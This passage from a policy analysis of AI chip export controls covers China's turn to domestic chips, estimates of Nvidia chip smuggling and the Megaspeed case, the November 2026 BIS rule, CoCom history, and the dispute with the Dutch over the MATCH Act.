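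Purchase mandates were already pushing buyers toward Chinese chips. Khaleej Times reports that many of the computing centres local governments built in 2025 came with implicit orders to "buy Chinese". Leading cities aim to get 70 percent of their AI chips from Chinese sources by 2027, and Shanghai has set the same target for its data centres, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Chinese AI GPU needs and ambitions*. Beijing has also told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad, Tom's Hardware reports, while the US licences require them to keep H200s inside China, so a company that obeyed both governments could use H200s almost nowhere. These orders came after the first export controls and may be partly a response to them. CSIS says that Chinese buyers of older chips also switch to domestic suppliers voluntarily, to protect themselves against future restrictions.

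Direct subsidies seem to matter less to chip designers. In the first nine months of 2026, Cambricon booked 123 million yuan of one-off government grants, about 1.3 percent of its revenue, according to 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Its net profit was 3.7 billion yuan, or 39 percent of revenue. The grants figure excludes regular support tied to its ordinary business, and the state also pays for factories and data centres. Still, a company with such margins gains much less from grants than from a market with few foreign rivals, which Washington and Beijing both helped to create.

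Chipmaking machines offer a better test of Fouquet's argument, because the Netherlands has blocked sales of one kind to China and allowed sales of another. Seven years after the Dutch blocked the first sale of an EUV machine, China still had none of its own in production. The block probably gave China more reason to build one, but that hasn't yet been enough. Chinese factories bought many of the DUV machines that ASML could sell them, as Fouquet would expect. One Chinese industry figure quoted by Zhang expects domestic lithography machines to become gradually more competitive only between 2028 and 2030. Fouquet himself says China has a very long way to go, so the threat of new rivals seems rather distant.

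ASML's case for selling to China is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. An Nvidia chip sold in China competes with Huawei's, but an ASML machine sold there may help SMIC make more Huawei chips. A government that wanted to hold back Huawei would allow chip sales and block machine sales, while one that wanted to limit China's computing power today would block both.

The controls probably brought the switch to Chinese chips forward by several years, and Beijing's policy has made it last. Huang is right that Nvidia's customers didn't want to leave, but lifting the controls wouldn't necessarily bring them back, because their own government now decides how many Nvidia chips they can have. In the short run, the controls may not even have raised Huawei's sales very much. An analyst quoted by ABC News says that demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply, and a company that already sells everything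 it makes can't sell more when a rival leaves. It can charge higher prices, though, and it gains customers who help fix its software.

### What would make the loss permanent

Each company that rewrites its software for Huawei's Ascend chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia. Huawei's engineers learn from the faults that customers find, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to adopt. Nvidia built much of its lead by working with leading AI developers in the same way. Epoch AI thinks this process has begun in China but is at an early stage, and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

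Beijing could close the market to foreign chips even if the software gap remained. Cambricon and its rivals are spending heavily on the assumption that domestic demand will last. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* suggested that Chinese suppliers could have more capacity than their customers need by 2027, which would push prices down. Beijing would then have a strong reason to keep Nvidia out, since better imported chips could ruin companies in which it and many Chinese investors have put money. Those companies would also have reason to lobby against imports.

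Chinese buyers could return to imported chips for several reasons. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's best, on paper, to 17.5 times in 2027, and Huawei's stock of foreign memory is running out. If Chinese memory production falls behind schedule, companies such as ByteDance will press Beijing harder for imports. Huawei's chips are cheaper, but at Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's best Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 would still give buyers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, with about the same memory speed per dollar.

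Beijing already steers its limited H200 imports towards training, which shows roughly how the market would divide between Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia has probably permanently lost much of the market for chips that run models, where Chinese chips are already good enough and slower memory can sometimes suffice. It could regain sales of chips for training new models, at least until Chinese chips and software improve.

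### What remains to be sold or denied

The sales that exporters could win back have shrunk. If Beijing admitted the 200,000 or so H200s that officials were reportedly willing to approve in July, Nvidia would earn $5 billion to $7 billion at last year's prices, about a tenth to a seventh of Huang's $50 billion. Changing Washington's rules can't recover the rest unless Beijing changes its rules too.

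The security value of denying China chips has fallen too, but probably by less. The 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei can make in 2026 would be plenty for China's armed forces and a few leading laboratories, if Beijing gave them priority, but far too few for a large AI industry. The million or so H200s that Washington was ready to license would have more than doubled that supply. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

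The earlier inequality suggested that a ban would be most fragile if a few domestic chips defeated most of its purpose while exporters could still regain their sales. But Beijing's import limits have removed much of the market, and Huawei's output is so low that the ban still serves much of its purpose. That should make it easier for Washington to keep blocking sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The ban could become more fragile by 2030 in Epoch AI's optimistic case, in which Huawei would make 14 to 20 times as much computing power as in 2026.

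Few states outside an AI agreement could follow China's path. China has its own foundry, memory makers and chip designers, hundreds of DUV machines, and customers large enough to pay for several generations of inferior products. A smaller state would have to buy its chips from someone else, and if China stayed out of the agreement, Huawei could in principle supply them. Huawei can't yet meet demand even in its home market, but a ban meant to last for decades would have to allow for a time when it can. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders would eventually work only if China had joined the agreement, or if chipmaking machines and memory were kept so scarce that Huawei had no chips to spare.

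## What smuggling cases show about suppliers' incentives

Smuggling may explain part of the large, unidentified Nvidia share in IDC's count of the Chinese market. The supplier of a smuggled chip need not have planned the smuggling. When it sells servers to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia, it records the same revenue whether they stay there or go on to Shenzhen.

### When it pays not to ask

Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that American law gives exporters a reason to know as little as possible about where their chips end up. Their working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Prosecutors have to show that a company broke the rules wilfully. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving that the company knew, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Its guidance does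 warn that a company that ignores red flags risks being found to have "knowledge" of a violation, and that deliberate ignorance makes the penalty worse. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren reminded the Commerce Secretary of this guidance in a March 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS $252 million for 56 shipments of chipmaking equipment, worth about $126 million, to SMIC, which is on the Entity List. The fine was twice the value of the goods and, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), the legal maximum. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest penalty in its history. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a misunderstanding of the rules. The settlement came more than three years after the last shipment, in July 2022, and the fine was less than 1 percent of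 the company's annual revenue.

Suppose a seller earns a profit of m on each dollar of sales, and there is a chance q that BIS will fine it two dollars for that dollar. Ignoring signs of smuggling is profitable on average if m is greater than 2q. The table uses Nvidia's average gross margin and two invented margins.

| Seller | Profit per dollar of sales | Looking away pays if the chance of a maximum fine is below |
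|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $0.75 | 37.5% |
| Toolmaker | $0.50 | 25% |
| Server maker or reseller | $0.10 | 5% |

A supplier's incentives depend on the chance that BIS will fine it, which is much smaller than the chance that somebody will discover the smuggling. Applied Materials itself shipped the machines to SMIC, so BIS had an obvious company to fine. A supplier that sold to a middleman can say the middleman deceived it, which may well be true.

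Nvidia has less to gain from diversion than the table suggests. As long as it has more orders than it can fill, diversion adds little to its profit, because another customer would usually have bought the chips that end up in China. In a slump, diversion would add a lot. Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Server makers and resellers compete with each other for orders, so a middleman may bring them sales they would not otherwise have made.

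### How many chips got through

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had put the chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips at only 50 percent. They multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year, relying mainly on press interviews with sellers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses part of the model, gives the ranges as about 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the lowest figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest 1.8 million, so a wide range is to be expected.

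Epoch AI estimated that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first added up the cases that prosecutors and reporters had alleged, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave 530,000. The second estimated how many chips resellers in China had sold, which gave 700,000.

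Both calculations used some of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their sources were separate. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, had reached 452,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, but it started from the CNAS figure for 2024, so the three estimates don't confirm one another. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of diversion comes to light. It assumed 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent that drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The export-side total would be eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent.

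Epoch AI's middle estimate is equivalent to about 466,000 chips. At $31,000 each, the price implied by the largest criminal case, they would be worth about $14.5 billion, or 4 percent of Nvidia's combined revenue in fiscal 2025 and 2026. Nvidia would have received less, because the price covers whole servers. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, alleges that more than 20 percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 computing revenue depended on China, counting sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as smuggling. Warren cited the claim in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

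### Whom prosecutors have charged

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a 17 November joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. The table lists the main cases in Warren's letter, plus one from *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026).

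| Announced | Allegation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Diversion to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Millions of dollars |
| December 2025 | Exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s | $160m |
| March 2026 | Diversion of servers by three people linked to Supermicro | $510m |
| 2026 | Server smuggling by the owner of a technology reseller | $300m |

Most of these allegations remain unproven. One case, involving a company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case that probably reached China.

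Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that the three defendants, including a Supermicro co-founder, steered $2.5 billion of its servers to one front company. Prosecutors have specified only $510 million worth that reached China, but they also allege that the front company's brokers diverted most of the servers there. Supermicro has said that it follows all US export rules. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant, but both would have earned money on the servers whoever ended up using them.

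### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power and keeps servers in Malaysia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI says it's possible that none were diverted. Megaspeed's chips make up about two-fifths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, so whether they were diverted matters for estimates of smuggling as a whole.

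The next table separates what the US government has confirmed from what rests on other accounts. The October 2025 entry comes from The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The other unconfirmed entries come from *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), published by Public Trust Tracker, a website that collects press reports about alleged misconduct.

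| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opened an investigation | US government |
| May 2025 | Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | US government |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singapore officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang | US government |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation | US government |
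| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials about the case, and they declined to meet | Unnamed official |
| September 2025 | Singapore asked for American help and received little | Singapore |
| October 2025 | Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed and found no diversion | Nvidia |

Megaspeed told the Times that it complied with all laws, including US export rules. As of early December 2026, prosecutors hadn't announced any charges against it.

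Nvidia's public statements are hard to reconcile with its actions. In May 2025, the month investigators asked for its records, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In June the company stopped selling to Megaspeed. In October its spokesman called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud", a strange description of a company that had bought billions of dollars of hardware. Nvidia's decision to stop selling shows that it had doubts about Megaspeed that it didn't share with the public. The decision doesn't prove that Huang's statement was false, because a company can refuse to supply a customer it merely suspects.

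The August emails raise the question of whether Nvidia slowed the investigation. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told BIS staff that the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. When the staff forwarded the emails, Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce reportedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a suggestive order of events, but that order alone doesn't show that Nvidia's contact caused the pause, and a civil agency has good reason to pause when prosecutors take over.

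Other evidence is less reassuring. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance". The Justice and Commerce departments left the August emails out of their November account of the case. On 16 November Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." But a year and a half without charges isn't unusual, given how long the Applied Materials case took.

The case became a scandal because of Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The New York Times reported on 8 November 2026 that a classified memo had warned senior officials that he was close to a Chinese spy. Nvidia's board said the same day that it would investigate, and Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was looking into it. Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, but CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*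 (2026) reported that the board had been preparing to remove him. Beijing denied the spying allegation, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed that it is investigating Huang.

Nobody has shown that the relationship affected Nvidia's sales. On the day he resigned, senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats are also asking whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce affected the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Before that inquiry opened, three Republican House committee chairs had asked Huang on 4 November to attend a closed briefing.

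### The rule of 19 November

A week after Huang's resignation, new BIS restrictions took effect on the countries where suspected middlemen operate. BIS (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but only have to report the sale if the buyer is American or American-owned.

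Exporters also need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to Chinese-owned companies. An H100 or H200 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 of either chip. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra, the limit is a little over 200 chips, or fewer than 30 servers. It would be 2,500 chips only if each scored 4,800, the licensing threshold for China.

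BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading customers across several connected sites. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese-owned customers after buying the chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm thinks some of BIS's statements about whether past arrangements were legal are open to dispute. In April, Epoch AI had described renting chips abroad to Chinese customers as generally legal and left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate.

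The new rule could cost Nvidia far more than a fine. Jefferies estimated that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in a year, three to four times what all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were probably worth. If smuggling led to the rule, Nvidia could lose much more from it than it gained. But nobody could have predicted a loss that large in 2024, and honest customers in Malaysia and Singapore bear part of the cost. A reseller that made its profit on one large order loses much less than Nvidia.

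On 17 November, Nvidia set up an export control committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. In her June letter, Warren had asked whether the board had examined Nvidia's compliance after the Supermicro indictment. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Export compliance staff will report to it as well as to the chief executive, so they can take suspicions about a customer directly to directors, which matters if the chief executive has a personal connection to that customer. The committee should also make it harder for Nvidia to claim ignorance. Its members still direct a company that profits from the sales, so outside checks remain necessary.

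### Making it costly not to know

A fine can deter a supplier only if BIS is reasonably likely to impose it. If that chance were 5 percent, the fine would have to reach 15 times the value of the sale to outweigh a 75 percent profit margin. Improving detection is probably easier than persuading Congress to authorise fines of that size.

Location checks would improve detection the most. The Chip Security Act, now attached to the annual defence package, would require tracking of exported chips. Grunewald and Fist propose software that lets owners prove that their chips aren't in China, for example by timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds or less to go from a server in Singapore to a chip and back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. With such checks,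 Nvidia could have found out much sooner whether Megaspeed's 50,000 chips were missing. But the checks don't show who is using a chip, so they can't replace controls on remote access.

Nvidia objects mainly that foreign buyers will distrust chips with tracking features. It blames American tracking proposals for Beijing's 2025 accusation that the H20 had security flaws. Buyers elsewhere might also worry about Washington knowing where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that supports tighter controls, argues that every chip sold to an adversary leaves one fewer for American firms. If so, Nvidia would lose little revenue by stopping diversion.

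Liability for resellers would put pressure on the companies most tempted to ignore smuggling. At a 10 percent margin, a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to cancel the expected profit. But a front company with no assets can't pay a fine. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* therefore recommends that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping firms that report to BIS. The Semiconductor Industry Association points to voluntary steps companies already take, such as auditing distributors and banning resale by contract. Grunewald and Fist doubt that these achieve much, because most smuggling probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. They acknowledge that stricter checks would cost exporters money but think Nvidia can easily afford them.

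BIS also lacks the staff to check buyers itself. In 2024 it spent about $55 million on enforcement, less than a quarter of the Applied Materials fine, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The White House requested $313 million for the whole agency in fiscal 2026, up from $191 million, but more money wouldn't let BIS investigate freely inside China.

Rewards for informants may be the cheapest remedy. A similar programme at the US securities regulator has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011, according to Grunewald and Fist. Senators from both parties proposed one for export controls in April 2025. It would be open to the supplier's own sales staff, who may know things about a customer that no inspector could find out. Grunewald and Fist also want to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of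 the penalty. Exporters would presumably resist this, since they could face lawsuits that regulators had chosen not to bring.

### The weakest member of a coalition

In a coalition, smugglers would go through whichever member checked least. If four members each caught half of the smuggled chips and a fifth caught one in twenty, most buyers would use the fifth, and the coalition would catch closer to 5 percent of them than the members' average of 41 percent. Something like this happened after Russia invaded Ukraine, when American chip companies' exports to Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan rose enormously. A lenient member would gain data centres and trade, but the whole coalition would bear the risk.

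The Megaspeed case shows that even a willing government may be unable to investigate smuggling alone, because the sales records, the suppliers and the accused can all be in different countries. Members of a coalition would need a shared register of accelerators and their owners, and a duty to answer one another's requests by a deadline. Location checks suit a coalition particularly well because a few chip designers could build them into the chips, so they would not depend on the quality of each member's customs service. Most of those designers are American, so other members, especially China, might insist that an international body hold the data.

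A state outside such an agreement would usually be a smaller buyer than China, but it could still attract smugglers by paying high prices. The coalition could give its weakest enforcers a reason to improve by setting the consequences of poor enforcement in advance. For instance, a member that couldn't account for 5 percent of its chips might need individual licences for new ones until it found them. Malaysia and Singapore now face such licences, but Washington imposed them suddenly and published no conditions for lifting them.

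## How allied governments have shared the cost

Malaysia and Singapore had no say in the licences that Washington imposed on them in November 2026. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more to bargain with, because their companies make machines and memory that American companies can't fully replace. Washington has asked allies to give up sales for security reasons since 1949, and its longest-running arrangement lasted until 1994.

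### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western exports of arms and advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and China. It grew to 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They met in Paris, mostly in secret. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the rules on its own companies. *Economic Containment* (1992), by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, is a detailed history of the committee.

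Members kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. Changing a list or granting an exception for one company to sell a listed item required every member's consent. Any member could therefore block a rival's sale, and a government that wanted an exception had to show its competitors what it planned to sell. For weaker versions of listed goods, governments could approve sales at their own discretion and report them to the others.

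CoCom's members disagreed about the purpose of the embargo. Washington wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy, while most West European governments wanted to withhold only goods of direct military value. Their positions were close for a few years around the Korean War, but in 1954, under British pressure, the members sharply cut the list of embargoed goods. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer treat China more strictly than the Soviet Union. Most other members followed, while the United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971. CoCom survived by dropping the controls that most members no longer supported.

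American companies complained that Europeans sold goods that American firms could not, and Europeans suspected Washington of blocking exceptions to CoCom's export controls to protect American firms. In the 1970s the United States became the heaviest user of exceptions, which Mastanduno thinks weakened its standing to refuse them to other members. He argues that CoCom worked best when Washington kept the list of controlled goods short and its own licensing strict.

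After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980. Argentina declined to join him and sold the Soviets much of the grain instead. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981 to please American farmers. The next year, he tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan withdrew the measure after five months.

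The worst known breach of CoCom's controls came from a company's deception, not a disagreement between governments. In 1982–84 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped four computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could shape quieter propellers for submarines. Toshiba Machine got its licences by describing the machines as simpler models, so CoCom's members had no chance to object. An employee of the trading company that arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Toshiba Machine earned about $17 million from the sale, while every navy that had to track Soviet submarines bore the cost. Congress later barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling in the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its export-control law.

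CoCom lasted 45 years partly because its members gave up little. Exports to the communist countries were only a few percent of most members' total, so exporters' potential profit (V in the earlier inequality) was small. ASML, by contrast, expects a fifth of its sales to come from China this year. CoCom's members also agreed on who the enemy was, and the Europeans and Japanese depended on American troops for their defence. The United States bore more than its share of the cost, by giving Marshall aid at the start and by controlling its own companies' exports more strictly than other members controlled theirs. A 1951 law required the president to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents used the exemptions and never ended any country's aid under the law.

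Allied governments lost their veto over one another's sales when the Soviet threat ended. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia. They exchange information about sales they have refused, but any member may approve a sale that another has refused.

### What The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul gave up

According to Reuters, American officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report before the Dutch government stopped ASML's first EUV delivery to China in 2019. Stopping the delivery cost the Netherlands little, and the country received no public reward for it.

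Restricting DUV machines was a harder request. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding in Washington. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and the Netherlands has required them for the more advanced immersion DUV machines since September 2023. Neither government named China in its rules. The Dutch trade minister said she wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid dependence on others and preserve the country's lead. Japan also cited preventing military use. China announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, within days of the Dutch publishing their rule.

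In return, Japan and the Netherlands kept control of their own export decisions. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted machines from those two countries but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The Dutch government had already taken over licensing of two older immersion models that September, so ASML applied to Dutch officials instead of American ones. In 2025 it extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment. ASML and Tokyo Electron also had months to deliver equipment before the rules began, and could keep selling everything the rules didn't cover.

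South Korea wasn't part of the 2023 understanding. Washington let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories, but Seoul must now ask for that permission again every year.

In May 2023, Beijing barred the American memory chipmaker Micron from supplying China's critical infrastructure. The Financial Times had reported that Washington wanted Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. A South Korean vice minister said the companies would decide for themselves. Complying would have meant asking them to give up sales to protect an American competitor, with no gain in security.

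### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill that would replace these negotiated arrangements with a deadline. As drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) gives officials 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories it covers and 90 days to report to Congress on talks with allies. After 150 days they must either certify that the supplier countries have matched American controls or extend those controls to the machines of any country that hasn't. They may postpone this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is already taking verifiable steps. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension.

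The draft would stop sales to China of all immersion DUV machines, including old models, and of several etching and thin-film deposition tools. It would also cover any equipment that Chinese companies can't yet make in volume to a comparable standard. The ban would apply to any foreign machine that contains American parts or a chip presumed to have been made using American technology, which probably means nearly every modern machine. American toolmakers would face the same ban by the same date.

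The draft bill would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix. Officials could lift the American controls for an ally that adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls. This is close to the enforcement by default that Trager and colleagues wanted, but the bill would give the Dutch no remedy if Washington relaxed its own controls. The bill would expire after five years.

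The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" for allies as the best way to align controls. It directs officials to assess such incentives for Congress but doesn't name any.

Senate leaders put the bill in their version of the annual defence package in July, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Negotiators have since softened its ban on servicing to a licence requirement. Servicing may matter more than new machines. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without ASML's maintenance their factories would produce more and more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. Under the compromise, American officials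 would decide case by case whether to allow that maintenance.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Based on this year's forecast, that is more than €6 billion in sales, over four times what China paid for servicing and upgrades in 2025. He was presumably including lost sales of new machines, which customers wouldn't buy if nobody could repair them. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reported that JPMorgan estimated the MATCH Act would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Dassen also objected that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese rivals. But John Moolenaar, one of its sponsors, told a Dutch newspaper that China would inevitably use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out anyway, IO+ reported.

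### The Dutch refusal

Dutch ministers lobbied against the bill in Washington for months. By June, cabinet members were making their second visit in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In late September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise with Trump (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026)).

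The Dutch government formally rejected the US bill on chip export curbs in November. Its foreign ministry argued that each country sets its own export rules and that measures reaching beyond a country's borders are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch said they would rather judge licences case by case. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament: "We will not simply be told what to do." He said that if Congress passed the act, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

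That request has a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration stopped enforcing a year and a half before removing it. But BIS had written that rule itself. If the administration ignored a statute with fixed deadlines, it would have to explain why to Congress, and the bill's main Senate sponsor is a Republican.

In early December, Dutch Prime Minister Jetten, standing beside President Macron in Paris, called the US MATCH Act "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, and Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should settle export controls by consultation. The White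 House told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official whom 葉 quotes. The Dutch are therefore negotiating with both an administration that says the demand is not its own and Congress, which can't sign an agreement.

### Do gaps between allies only move the sales?

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that uneven controls punish the strictest country without stopping the buyer. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, describes the bill as closing a gap between American and allied rules. Crosignani and colleagues' research supports this argument, finding that allied companies gained 14 to 17 percent in revenue when American rivals lost a listed Chinese customer.

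For toolmakers, however, the evidence is mixed. Tokyo Electron's dependence on China stayed close to that of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, whereas it should have risen far above theirs if Tokyo Electron had taken over the business that American companies lost. All four grew mainly by selling equipment that none of the governments restricted. Some substitution probably occurred in the most advanced factories, where American engineers had to stop work in October 2022 and Japanese and Dutch engineers did not, but company-wide figures would not show it.

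The complaint about an uneven playing field fits lithography least well. No American company makes machines like ASML's, so a sale that the Dutch allow takes no business from an American competitor. ASML's rivals for those orders are Nikon and Canon. The complaint applies better to Tokyo Electron, which competes with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition. Critics of ASML's sales object on security grounds, arguing that DUV machines let SMIC make chips for Huawei. FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

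The Dutch could accept that argument and still ask why they should bear so much of the cost. A gap in export controls also does harm until governments close it. A new 150-day deadline would give China another chance to stock up on chipmaking equipment, as it did before Dutch licensing began in 2023.

### Five ways to divide the burden

A coalition can let the losses fall where they may, or move some of them to members that lose less.

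| Scheme | Who pays | How members would measure losses | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | Each country's exporters, in proportion to their old sales | No need to | Yes: CoCom's lists |
| Compensation | Taxpayers in countries that lose less | Lost profit compared with a base year | Yes: aid to Iraq's neighbours in 1990–91 |
| Purchase guarantees | Governments that take the unsold goods | Unsold stock at an agreed price | Within one country: American grain in 1980 |
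| Pooled tariff revenue | Importers, and partly their suppliers | A formula for dividing the pool | The EU pools customs duties, but not for this purpose |
| Right to consult | Nobody, unless the talks produce an offer | Each government submits its own estimate | Yes: Article 50 of the UN Charter |

The same export limits cost some countries much more than others, although equal limits look fair and are the easiest to check. ASML's Chinese sales of about €9 billion equal roughly 0.75 percent of Dutch national income. The same share of American national income would be about $240 billion a year, three times what American chip companies sold to China in 2024. This comparison slightly overstates what the Netherlands stands to lose, since part of the price of an ASML machine goes to suppliers abroad, such as the German company that makes its lenses.

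Compensation could correct this at a modest cost. If the other members paid half of ASML's lost gross profit of about €5 billion in the first year, and reduced the payment in equal steps to nothing after four years, the total would be €6.25 billion. That is around $7 billion, less than a tenth of Nvidia's operating income in its latest quarter. The size of the loss would be hard to agree on. Nvidia's estimate of its H20 sales in one quarter was at least thirty times too high, and a company that knew the base year in advance would rush deliveries into it. It would be safer to use a past year and reduce payments on a fixed schedule, whatever the company later claims.

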